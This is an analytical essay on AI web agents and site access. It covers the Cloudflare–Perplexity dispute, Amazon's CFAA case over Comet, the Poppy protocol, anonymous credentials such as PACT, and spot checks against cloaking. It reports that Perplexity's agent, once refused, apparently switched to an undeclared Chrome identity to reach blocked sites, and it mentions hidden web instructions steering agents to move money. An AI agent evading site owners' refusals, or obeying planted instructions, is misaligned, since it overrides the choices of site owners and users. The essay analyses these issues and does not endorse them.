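Declaring also makes it easier for a dominant site to shut out rivals. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, and its robots.txt file now bars several more of OpenAI's programs, including ones for search and browsing, as Digiday reports. Perplexity made this argument in court, accusing Amazon of trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). A commercial motive doesn't prove that the block is unjustified, because Amazon may also have a legitimate security concern.

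The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defends automated access because journalists, researchers and comparison-shopping tools depend on it. It sees publishers and large technology companies as threats to that access. A site that served declared agents fairly would largely address this concern, so the argument supports disguising an agent as an ordinary browser only where declared agents can't get the page.

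Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, raised a related worry in 2023 when it opposed Web Environment Integrity, a proposal by Google engineers to let sites check whether a visitor's browser was running in a trustworthy environment. Mozilla warned that using such checks to detect non-human traffic would probably obstruct assistive technology, archives and search crawlers. Web Bot Auth is milder because signing is voluntary and ordinary browsers work as before. Mozilla's objection would apply more strongly if sites began to refuse every visitor that couldn't prove what it was.

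Widespread checks would also give power to the companies that perform them, especially Cloudflare and Akamai, each of which keeps its own list of recognised bots. A vendor that loses its place on either list can lose access to many sites at once.

### Cloudflare's charge against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its identity to get around blocks. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they barred it in robots.txt and blocked both its declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Robb Knight had earlier found, in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, that Perplexity loaded pages without its advertised name and from IP addresses outside its published range.

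To test the complaints, Corral and colleagues bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. They used robots.txt to bar all automated visitors and added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared programs. They then asked Perplexity about the domains, and it gave detailed answers about their content.

Cloudflare says that Perplexity-User first requested content under its own name and that, when it was blocked, another program requested the content while identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac, from unlisted addresses that kept changing. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared program and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one, across tens of thousands of domains. By those figures, undeclared requests made up 11% to 23% of the total.

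In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. When the researchers removed the rule and showed it a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other program tried to fetch the page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added Perplexity's undeclared program to a blocking rule available to all Cloudflare customers.

Perplexity replied within days in a blog post, *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web* (2025). The company argued that its assistant shouldn't count as a crawler because it fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, and doesn't store the page or use it for training. Perplexity also believed that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed millions of requests from Browserbase's hosted browsers to it, and said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It warned of a two-tier internet in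 which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools.

Perplexity's reply is more convincing about the volume of traffic than about the company's conduct. Cloudflare attributed the traffic to Perplexity by fingerprint, and outsiders can't check that attribution. But a mistake about the volume wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe new sites that had blocked it. If a rented browser fetched those pages at Perplexity's request, Perplexity was still responsible for the visit.

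Perplexity's main defence fits the test better than Cloudflare's word "crawling" does, because a person had asked about each domain by name. Load was probably a minor issue, since 3 to 6 million requests a day spread over, for example, 30,000 sites would average only 100 to 200 per site. The remaining objection is the change of name after a refusal. A program that had always presented itself as a browser could claim to be one, but according to Cloudflare, Perplexity's program first identified itself to owners who had specifically refused it, and a disguised one then accessed their sites.

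Cloudflare sells bot control, and it assured customers in its post that its products already caught the undeclared traffic. It therefore has a commercial interest in the story, but that is not a reason to doubt the test on the new domains. The assurance also suggests that the disguise achieved little on sites that used Cloudflare's stronger defences.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns the Assistant in Comet, an AI agent that runs inside the user's own browser. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a formal demand to stop had failed.

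Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon also complained that the Assistant shopped in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent.

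On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

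On appeal, the case depended on whether Perplexity or the user had visited Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, its Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity argued that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's and that the Assistant acted only at the user's direction. Amazon replied that servers that direct an agent through its checkout are not passive. It called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

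The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity against Amazon on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon, so it is the user who accesses the store, with the Assistant's help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) concerns access by a person, and even an advanced tool is not a person. The judges also noted that the CFAA is a criminal law, so courts should read its ambiguities against liability. A ruling for Amazon might have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access the store.

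Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. It called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August opinion had warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

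The decision supports the view that an agent is its user's browser, but only under one law and for one design. The judges left open other claims, such as tort, and didn't set general rules for agents. Under the ruling, Amazon remains free to detect and block Comet.

Wilson Sonsini advises vendors to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the sites their agents use, which favours local agents over hosted ones. Local agents are also the hardest for sites to recognise, so vendors who follow this advice may disclose less, even if disclosure wasn't the reason for their choice.

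### The blocks of autumn 2026

By October, many sites were refusing agents that people had only just started to use. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for phones, in September, and Amazon soon blocked it. Slashdot's extract from The Verge lists other cases. Delta Air Lines stopped agents from booking tickets, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they kept agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Users of agents from OpenAI, xAI and Instinct reported trouble at Amazon, and some people found that Cars.com and Amtrak no longer worked with their agents.

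Some of these refusals may be accidental, since sites can mistake agents for scrapers, as Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. User reports can't show which refusals are deliberate, but written policies give a partial count of deliberate bans. In a D3 Research survey described by eCommerceNews, 693 sites, about one in eight of those with readable policies, barred at least one agent that can shop or act for a customer.

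Meta responded that a company that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it, according to Neely (2026) in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Neely, who advises companies on AI, thinks the blocks could be a bargaining position or the start of a lasting split between sites that admit agents and sites that block them. Yelp's offer to admit agents that pay fits the bargaining explanation. Shopify opened to agents early. In September, Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Shopify was letting Muse users pay through its checkout.

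On 6 October, Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, an open standard for agents and companies. Their partners include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). The protocol's website describes companies' present choice as either blocking an agent or letting it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could. Companies then try to detect agents, while agents try to avoid detection.

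Poppy lets companies offer intermediate levels of access. A company publishes a file at `/.well-known/poppy.json` that lists what agents may do and how they can connect. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the customer signs in, and require the customer's approval for a booking. The customer normally decides how much access to grant and signs in on the hotel's own page, so the agent never needs the password.

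The first draft offered a choice between read-only and write access, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Permissions have since become more precise. Park's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the version released in November, reproduces an example with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing them and using saved addresses. Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically and that Muse looks for it on every site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, their files used version 0.4, which doesn't work with 1.0.

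Poppy would solve much of the access problem for companies that want agents as customers. It wouldn't help at a site like Amazon, which doesn't want them, because each company still chooses which agents to allow. Poppy also lets a company follow an agent in one session across web pages, data feeds and conversations, and recognise the signed-in customer on each page. Its published building blocks don't include a promise to show agents the same prices as people.

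Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses will learn patterns of demand that could be used for price discrimination. He also asks whether an agent without certification could still reach a business. For similar reasons of competition, AEI's *The coming fight to define the agentic web* argues that governments shouldn't favour one protocol this early.

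### Crawlers, single fetches and logged-in browsers

Much of the disagreement comes from applying one rule to visitors that have little in common.

| | Mass crawler | Fetch for one user | Agent in a logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Potentially thousands of pages from one site | Usually a page or a few per question | Similar to a person's browsing |
| Who can answer for it | The vendor, if the site can identify it | The vendor, which knows which user asked | The account holder, and perhaps the vendor |
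| Effect of an altered page | Slow and spread over many answers | One wrong answer within seconds | A bad purchase, possibly aimed at that customer |

The case for declaring is strong for a mass crawler, because it can impose costs on a site, and an owner who doesn't want to supply training data has no other way to enforce that choice. Declared crawlers also make broader agreements possible. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic say they will honour one shared entry in robots.txt as an opt-out from AI training, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. The argument for appearing as an ordinary browser doesn't apply to a crawler, because it isn't doing a task its user would otherwise have done by hand.

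A single fetch imposes little load and is rarely worth complaining about, so whether an agent should declare itself when making one depends on the site. A bank has little to lose when an agent reads its rates, but a publisher earns its income from readers and loses some of that income each time an agent reads in their place. Sites will usually admit a declared fetcher from a large vendor. A small vendor has less to offer a site in return for admission, and more to gain from appearing as an ordinary browser.

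A site already knows whose account a logged-in browser is using. Amazon doesn't need to know which software clicked the button to suspend a customer who abuses its store. Declaring an agent in such a browser therefore adds less accountability than declaring a crawler does, and it helps a dishonest site pick out the agent and show it altered content.

Banks have a better argument than shops for wanting agents to declare themselves at this stage. An agent that has signed in as a customer can do whatever the customer can, and a hidden instruction on another website might cause it to move money. If the bank knows that an agent is acting, it can ask the customer to confirm a transfer. Without that check, some users would be less safe, which is a reason against a rule that agents should always appear as ordinary browsers.

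### Declaring to buy but not to read

An agent can compromise by browsing as an ordinary visitor and declaring itself only when it signs in, buys something or submits a form. For example, a saver's agent might open fifteen pages at five banks and submit one application. If it declares itself throughout, each bank has several chances to show it an altered page before the saver chooses a bank. If it waits until the application, the saver can choose based on the pages ordinary visitors see, and the chosen bank still learns that software filled in the form.

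The agent could also compare what it saw before and after declaring itself. If it saw a rate of 4.1% as an ordinary visitor but the application page offers 3.8% after it declares itself, it can stop and tell the saver. An agent that had declared itself from the start might have seen 3.8% throughout and had no reason to be suspicious.

Existing schemes come close to this without adopting it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth, lets a signed request state whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay, as AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* explains. Poppy requires more proof for more serious actions. Both distinguish reading from buying, but an agent using either can reveal itself while still reading. Anonymous credentials might offer another compromise at that stage by showing that an agent is legitimate without naming its vendor.

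The compromise works best for local agents, because a site may recognise a hosted agent even if the agent doesn't declare itself. It also doesn't help publishers, because reading is what they want to control or charge for. An agent that was refused and then returned identifying itself as Chrome would be doing what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of, even if it never bought anything.

Vendors and sites would also need to agree on which actions count as more than reading. A fare search changes nothing in the customer's account, but it can take far more computing than displaying an article. Putting the last concert ticket in a basket may keep it from other buyers for ten minutes, even if the user never buys it. A fair rule would require an agent to declare itself once its action commits the user or takes something away from other customers. Heavy searching would be subject to the same rate limits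 that apply to people.

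## Credentials that prove legitimacy without naming the vendor

A bank that wants to control automated traffic needs some assurance that an agent won't request its savings page thousands of times an hour, but it doesn't need to know which company runs the agent or which user sent it. An anonymous credential lets the agent prove that a party the bank trusts has vouched for it and that it is still within its request limit, without identifying the vendor or the user.

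A Web Bot Auth signature gives the bank the vendor's web address, which is enough to write a rule for that vendor's agents. Whether an anonymous credential prevents such a rule depends on who else holds the same kind.

### Privacy Pass, from login to page

Most current proposals build on Privacy Pass, a protocol that the IETF has standardised. It dates from 2018, according to Mozilla (2026), and was originally meant to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses, from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It involves four parties: a client that requests a page, an attester that has some information about the client, an issuer that signs tokens, and a site that accepts them.

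Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how this could work for agents, with the vendor as attester:

1. The saver logs in to the vendor's service. The vendor checks that the saver is within an allowance, such as 100 tokens an hour, and lets the agent ask the issuer for more.
2. The agent picks a random 32-byte number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs what it receives and returns it. The agent removes the disguise and is left with a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature form the token.
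4. The agent sends the token to the bank with its request. The bank checks the signature with the issuer's public key, checks that it has not seen the number before, and sends the page.

The vendor knows who the saver is, and the bank sees the token, but they can't link the token to the saver, even by comparing records. A vendor that let its users collect too many tokens would risk losing the issuer's trust. The tokens protect the saver from the site, but the vendor of a hosted agent also runs the client, so it can still see every page the agent opens.

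### A blind signature in small numbers

The disguise in steps 2 and 3 is called blinding, and arithmetic with remainders makes it possible. Suppose the issuer publishes n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. Every result below is the remainder after division by 33. With these values, raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the original number.

The agent wants a signature on the message 5 and picks 2 as its secret blinding factor:

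```
Agent blinds the message:   5 × 2^3 = 40       remainder 7
Issuer signs the result:    7^7 = 823,543      remainder 28
Agent unblinds:             28 / 2 = 14
Bank checks:                14^3 = 2,744       remainder 5
```

The agent multiplied its message by 2^3, and signing turned that factor into 2. Dividing by 2 therefore leaves the signature the issuer would have given the plain message. The bank needs only the public numbers to check this signature.

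The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the bank sees 5 and 14. The 7 could also have come from the message 13 with a blinding factor of 4, or from any of 18 other messages. If the bank later shows the token to the issuer, the issuer can't tell which of its signatures the token came from.

The key in this example is so small that anyone could work out the secret number from the public ones. Nobody can do that with the common 2,048-bit key, which has more than 600 digits. Clients also hash the message before blinding it. Otherwise, someone with signatures on two numbers could multiply those signatures to get a valid signature on a third number.

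### Credentials that keep count

Single-use tokens have drawbacks for agents that visit many sites. Issuing each one takes about half a kilobyte of traffic. If an agent showed two banks the same token, they could link its visits, so it needs separate tokens for each bank. A site that detects an attack can block the request, but it can't cancel the tokens the attacker still holds.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which an IETF working group is drafting, replace the stack of tokens with one credential. The agent can derive a fixed number of single-use proofs from it for each site. With a limit of 20, the saver's agent could send 20 requests to each of five banks, all at once if necessary, and the banks couldn't tell that they had the same visitor. ARC still doesn't let a site cancel a credential before the agent reaches the limit.

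Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) make cancellation possible by storing a hidden balance in the credential. Suppose an agent has 12 credits and the bank charges one per page. The agent proves that it has enough credits, and the bank returns a new credential worth 11 without learning either balance. The bank could charge more for a suspicious request. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains that it could also end the session at once by declining to return a credential. Because an agent must wait for each new credential before its next request, copies of the agent can't spend the same credential simultaneously. The wait also slows down an honest agent that wants to open ten pages at once.

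Cloudflare timed early versions of these schemes. The table scales its measurements to 1,000 requests.

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-signature tokens | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 0.8 MB |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 0.3 MB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 2.0 MB |

The newer schemes shift work from the issuer to the site that checks the credentials. Even ACT takes less than two milliseconds per request, so speed is unlikely to determine whether sites adopt them.

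A bigger obstacle is that both schemes currently require the issuer and the site to hold the same secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Cryptographers know how to build versions whose credentials anyone can check, but these require more computation.

### PACT, the browser makers' project

In December 2025, Trouton (2025), a Google engineer, asked a group at the web standards body W3C to discuss Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a proposal by Dennis Jackson of Mozilla. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* calls the proposal the first descendant of Privacy Pass backed by more than one browser. Prosopo sells a rival to existing CAPTCHAs, so it has an interest in the outcome.

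Apple has offered a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens, since 2022. It relies on the device maker to confirm that the visitor is using approved hardware and software. Mozilla objects that wide use would tie access to the web to expensive devices from a few manufacturers. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that any site should be able to vouch for users, and that other sites should decide whom to believe.

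In PACT, an anchor is a site that vouches for people. Suppose the saver subscribes to a newspaper. An attacker can't easily get thousands of paid subscriptions, so the newspaper can act as an anchor and give the saver's browser an endorsement. When the saver first visits a bank, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from the bank's moderator, which enforces the bank's limits. The moderator may be the bank itself or a service that many sites share. The moderator learns that one of the anchors on its list vouched for the visitor, but not which one. On later visits, the browser presents the credential, and the moderator raises or lowers the credential's hidden balance based on the visitor's behavior.

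In this scheme, an agent can carry its user's credentials, so that the user answers for what it does, or its vendor can become an anchor and vouch for it. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in London in May counted AI agents in browsers as user agents, and so among the visitors the system should help. Cloudflare's announcement describes the tokens as proof that "a human is in the loop", but Mozilla's design shows only that a visitor is within a limit tied to something scarce, and the person behind a delegated agent may not be supervising it.

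The technical work continues under another name in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, where Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) set out the roles and privacy requirements on 6 July. They work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, but the document is an individual draft without formal standing at the IETF. The IETF has created a mailing list for the subject outside its working groups. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not in use anywhere at the end of July, and Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

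Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, adapt the same techniques to automated clients as an alternative to signed names. An anchor first checks a bot's operator, for instance by confirming that it is a registered company or owns a domain, and issues an endorsement. The bot then gives each site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement. The proof includes a code computed for that site and the current time window. If the bot tries to collect a second allowance in the same window, the code repeats and the site can refuse. The April version, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), used ARC, while the July version uses MoLE with ACT.

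### What the bank still learns

A client's anonymity set is the group of clients that the site cannot distinguish from it. To see why the set matters, consider the bank from the earlier examples, whose visitors are 9,800 people and 200 agents. Assume that one vendor runs 120 of those agents, that everyone eligible for a credential presents one, and that the bank has no other clues. The bank gains 1 when an altered page misleads an agent and loses 50 when anyone else receives it.

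| Who can hold the credential | Anonymity set | Share that are agents | Bank's average result per altered page |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's agents | 120 | 100% | +1 |
| All vendors' agents | 200 | 100% | +1 |
| People and agents | 10,000 | 2% | −49 |

If an issuer or anchor serves only one vendor, identifying it also identifies the vendor. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site can treat anchors differently even when it can't distinguish an anchor's customers. The bank could still spare Google's agents and target a start-up's, as it could with signatures. A proof can hide which anchor was used only if the site accepts several. Schlesinger and colleagues note that if a moderator lists only one anchor, nothing about an endorsement's origin is hidden.

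A credential shared by all vendors' agents hides the vendor's name but still marks the visitor as an agent. Rescorla and Barnes's system makes it hard to single out a particular bot, but they list serving separate content to bots and people among the uses it supports. Hiding the vendor helps a small vendor's users, because the bank can no longer mislead them without altering the page for every vendor's agents and risking retaliation from all the vendors, including those best able to punish it.

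A credential shared by people and agents gives the bank no reason to alter the page. Schlesinger and colleagues explain that if an agent uses its owner's credential, the site can't tell from the credential whether the person or the agent presented it.

The mix of clients in the set matters more here than its size. By the threshold worked out earlier, an altered page is profitable only if slightly more than 98% of the clients are agents. With 200 agents, the bank breaks even at four other clients and loses money at five. A set of a million agents and no people would offer no protection against this kind of cloaking. Size does matter if the bank wants to recognise one customer's agent. A start-up with 12 users gives each of them an anonymity set of at most 12, however good the cryptography is.

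By the same arithmetic, these credentials may also help auditors. An outside auditor can't sign a request as OpenAI, but could register a test agent with an anchor that serves many vendors and receive the same kind of credential as everyone else's agents. Five visits by auditors among the 200 would then have the same effect as five visits by people, provided the bank couldn't recognise the auditors some other way.

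A mixed set forms only if ordinary people use the credentials. PACT could achieve this because browsers would collect and present them in the background. But Schlesinger and colleagues also allow agents to use a separate pool of anchors so that sites can tell them from people. A publisher that wants to charge agents and a bank that wants to mislead them both have reason to prefer the separate pool. Whether agents share a pool with people will affect targeted content more than the choice between ARC and ACT.

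### Ways to shrink the set

A site can combine a credential with whatever else it knows about a visitor. ChatGPT's hosted agent, for example, reports an unusual combination of processor cores and screen size. If no person's browser reported the same combination, the site could distinguish those agents from its other visitors, and the shared credential would no longer hide their vendor. Schlesinger and colleagues leave it to the makers of browsers and agents to deal with such clues. A shared credential therefore best suits a local agent, which can run in its owner's ordinary browser. Sending a Web Bot Auth signature as well would be enough to remove any agent's anonymity.

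Timing can narrow the set too. If an agent fetches an endorsement, exchanges it for a credential and presents the credential within a second, the anchor and the bank could match their records by time. The anchor may know the saver's name, so the match could reveal who is visiting. The MoLE draft discourages fetching endorsements on demand and suggests that clients avoid presenting a credential straight after receiving it. A browser used over weeks can easily follow that advice, but an on-demand fetcher with a user waiting for an answer has less time to delay, unless it has obtained credentials in advance.

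A dishonest site could also give each visitor a different key, then recognise the visitor when that key comes back. Or it could vary the list of anchors it accepts. If a client succeeds when the list contains only a newspaper and its rivals, the site learns something about what the client's owner reads. The proposed defence is to publish keys and lists so that clients can check that everyone receives the same ones. Vendors could also program their clients not to use a credential until enough other clients hold one of the same kind. This protects early users but makes it harder for a new anchor to get started.

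### Abuse that nobody can trace

The features that stop a bank from targeting one agent also stop it from holding that agent to account. Rescorla and Barnes say their system does not support blocklists of individual bots or audits of their behaviour. If someone tests stolen passwords through many anonymous visits, each visit may look harmless, and the bank will find it harder to link them. The bank can complain to the anchor, if it knows which one was involved, but the anchor can't trace the credential to a customer either.

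Limits contain some of the damage. Schlesinger and colleagues put the maximum at X × E requests for a client with E endorsements, each good for X requests before the moderator cuts it off. An abuser with five endorsements and 100 requests on each could send 500. Anchors therefore have to ration endorsements, but anyone who stole an anchor's signing key could create an unlimited supply.

Hiding the anchor also disadvantages honest visitors. A moderator that can't see who vouched for a newcomer must offer every newcomer the same initial allowance. Mozilla expects moderators to base this allowance on the weakest anchor on the list. A visitor with a paid subscription therefore starts with no more trust than one whose anchor checked very little, and has to earn a larger allowance through good behaviour.

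When an agent uses its owner's credential, the owner bears the consequences of its mistakes. If the agent reloads a page too often, the moderator may reduce the credential's balance, and the owner may then face more CAPTCHAs when browsing by hand. If many sites share a moderator, the penalty would apply on all of them. The system provides some accountability without identification, but it can penalize the owner for a fault in the vendor's software.

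### Gatekeepers and visitors without an anchor

The day after Cloudflare's announcement, rud.is (2026), the blog of an internet-measurement researcher, accepted most of the cryptography but criticized the lack of rules about who may issue tokens. The author expects tokens to become compulsory without anyone deciding to make them so. At first a token only lets a visitor skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry one, each site has reason to treat the rest with slightly more suspicion, until a visitor without a token can hardly get in.

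This is a prediction, but many sites already adopt strict defaults when an intermediary makes them easy, as the refusals of declared agents show. Mozilla answers that visitors without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so they would be no worse off than today. But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, which weakens that reassurance because it gives sites a good reason to stop offering them.

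The effects on agents would be uneven. An open-source agent in someone's browser could use its owner's credentials and would need no anchor of its own. A start-up that hosts its agents would have to persuade an anchor to vouch for them and then persuade sites to accept that anchor. The critic also lists web archives, feed readers, older devices and the scanners that researchers use to study internet security among the excluded visitors. Many of these have no user account to borrow trust from.

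The MoLE draft, which appeared two weeks after this criticism, addresses part of it. Any site can act as an anchor and each moderator chooses its own list, so no central body has to approve anyone. But moderators may all choose the same few large companies, especially if they can't see which anchors vouch for abusers. Schlesinger and colleagues also concede that large moderators will see more behaviour and make better decisions, which favours companies such as Cloudflare. Before Mozilla joined the project, it raised similar concerns in *CAPTCHA successor Privacy Pass has no easy answers for online abuse*, which judged the technology sound but warned of "a host of non-technical hazards" on the open web.

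Mozilla proposes a scoring system to help new anchors prove themselves. Each client would send an encrypted record of its anchor, split between several servers. Together the servers could calculate how much abuse came through each anchor without learning who had used it. A good score would let a small anchor win acceptance on evidence instead of reputation. The section on this system in the July draft is only a placeholder.

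Resale is another open problem, because people will collect tokens that have value on many sites and sell them to scrapers. The rud.is post argues that the natural defence is to tie tokens to approved hardware, which would bring back the device-maker control that PACT is supposed to avoid. That outcome isn't inevitable, because subscriptions and phone numbers also cost money to obtain in bulk. But free accounts are easier to farm, so moderators under attack would probably stop accepting them as anchors, even though they are also the cheapest option for honest users.

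The same critic wants independent issuers with a formal approval process and a right of appeal, a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without tokens, and exceptions for research, archives and accessibility tools. The first demand is practical. Web certificates, a precedent Rescorla and Barnes also use, have many issuers that follow common rules. The promise would be much harder to keep, because each site decides whom to admit and no protocol can make it admit visitors without tokens. Exceptions bring back the original problem, because a scraper can claim to be an archive and someone has to check.

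Rescorla and Barnes also describe a tradeoff in how many anchors there should be. Agents need a few widely accepted credentials, or they will keep reaching sites that require one they don't have. Having fewer anchors also makes anonymity sets larger, but it gives each anchor more power over who gets in.

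## Undeclared spot checks as a deterrent

A vendor that wants its agents to keep declaring themselves can also protect its users by making it risky for sites to send altered pages. Its agents sign their requests as usual, but the vendor or an independent auditor occasionally opens a page as an ordinary visitor just after an agent has read it, and compares the two copies.

A signature assures a bank that the altered copy of its savings page is going to an agent, and it also makes a comparison with the ordinary page unlikely unless there are spot checks. Spot checks create some risk of exposure every time the bank serves an altered copy, even when it is certain that the reader is an agent.

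### The chance of exposure

Mathematicians call problems of this kind inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines them as situations in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that someone obeys rules they have a reason to break. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the first ones date from the early 1960s and dealt with arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Later uses include audits and tax inspection, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes.

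In the simplest version, the vendor and the bank each choose at random. If the vendor checked every page, the bank would behave and the checks would be wasted effort. If the vendor then stopped checking, the bank would start cheating. The vendor therefore shouldn't check on a schedule that banks can learn. It also doesn't need to know how much each bank gains by cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* finds that an inspector's best plan depends only on how many inspections and how much time remain, whatever rewards the violator expects.

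Let s be the chance that the vendor checks a given visit, d the chance that a check on an altered page succeeds, and N the number of altered visits. The bank escapes one visit with probability 1 − sd, so over all N visits:

```
chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − s × d)^N
```

If the vendor checks one visit in 1,000 and half of its checks succeed, each altered page has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the bank. Cheating stops being profitable when the chance of exposure times the penalty exceeds the total gain. The last column gives the break-even penalty, assuming the bank gains 1 from each altered page.

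| Altered visits | Chance of exposure | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2,050 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 2,540 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 10,070 |

These penalties assume that the vendor acts only after all the visits are over. If it acts as soon as a check succeeds, the bank can't collect the later gains, and it has to weigh each page separately. A page gains g and brings an expected loss of s × d × penalty, so the vendor deters the bank when:

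```
penalty > g / (s × d) = 1 / 0.0005 = 2,000
```

This threshold is the same for any number of visits. If the vendor checks twice as often, it halves.

Whether a vendor can impose a penalty of 2,000 depends on the size of the site. Suppose an honest agent visit is also worth 1 to the bank. A large bank with 10,000 such visits a month would lose 10,000 for each month the vendor excluded it from answers. A local lender with 100 visits a month would lose only 100, so the exclusion would have to last more than 20 months. It would also take about 20 months, on average, for a check to expose the lender.

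The vendor could fix this by setting a minimum number of checks for each site. Five checks a month on the small lender would raise s to 5% and cut the threshold to 40, or about 12 days of exclusion. Checking 100,000 small sites that often, with two ordinary fetches per check, would take a million requests a month. Perplexity's declared fetcher made about that many in an hour, by Cloudflare's count.

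### When the site recognises the check

The formula assumes that each check has the same independent chance of success. If half of the cheating sites recognised every check and the other half recognised none, the chance of exposing a randomly chosen cheating site could never exceed 50%, however many visits the vendor checked. The average success rate would still be 0.5, but the 99% in the table would be far too high.

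A spot check compares the page a site sends to an agent with the page it sends to an ordinary visitor, so a site that recognises the check can defeat it by making the two match. If the site recognises the visit disguised as an ordinary one, it sends the altered page again. If an auditor makes both requests and the site recognises the one made under the agent's name as a test, it sends the ordinary page to both. A vendor can prevent the second evasion by using a page its agent fetched for a real user and making the ordinary visit afterwards, when the site has already sent the altered page.

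The timing can still reveal the check. If hardly anyone reads a page, a visit two seconds after ChatGPT's is suspicious. Waiting a random few hours would hide the connection, but the page might change in the meantime.

Search cloaking shows how much effort sites will put into recognising inspectors. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten cloaking products sold on underground forums for between $167 and $13,188. Several used a list of 54,166 IP addresses belonging to search engines and other crawlers. The list was updated twice a day, and a subscription cost $350 a year. Customers could send their visitors' addresses back to the list's owner, who used them to find new crawlers. Another list covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and some universities. Two products treated anyone who returned within 24 hours as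 a crawler.

Checks that an AI vendor ran from its own published addresses would therefore fail against any site that used such a list. But the lists had gaps. Invernizzi and colleagues fetched pages through data centres, their own home connections and prepaid mobile plans. Their addresses never appeared on the subscription list, even though they visited sites that used it.

The most convincing check uses a full browser on a home connection. About a tenth of popular sites refuse simpler programs that identify as Chrome, which leaves those programs with no page to compare. A full browser is also hard to distinguish from a customer's, so if the bank sends the altered page to every visitor it suspects of checking, some customers will receive it too. Zychlinski suggests that security services could also vary their disguise to suit each site, as the research system PhishParrot does using a language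 model.

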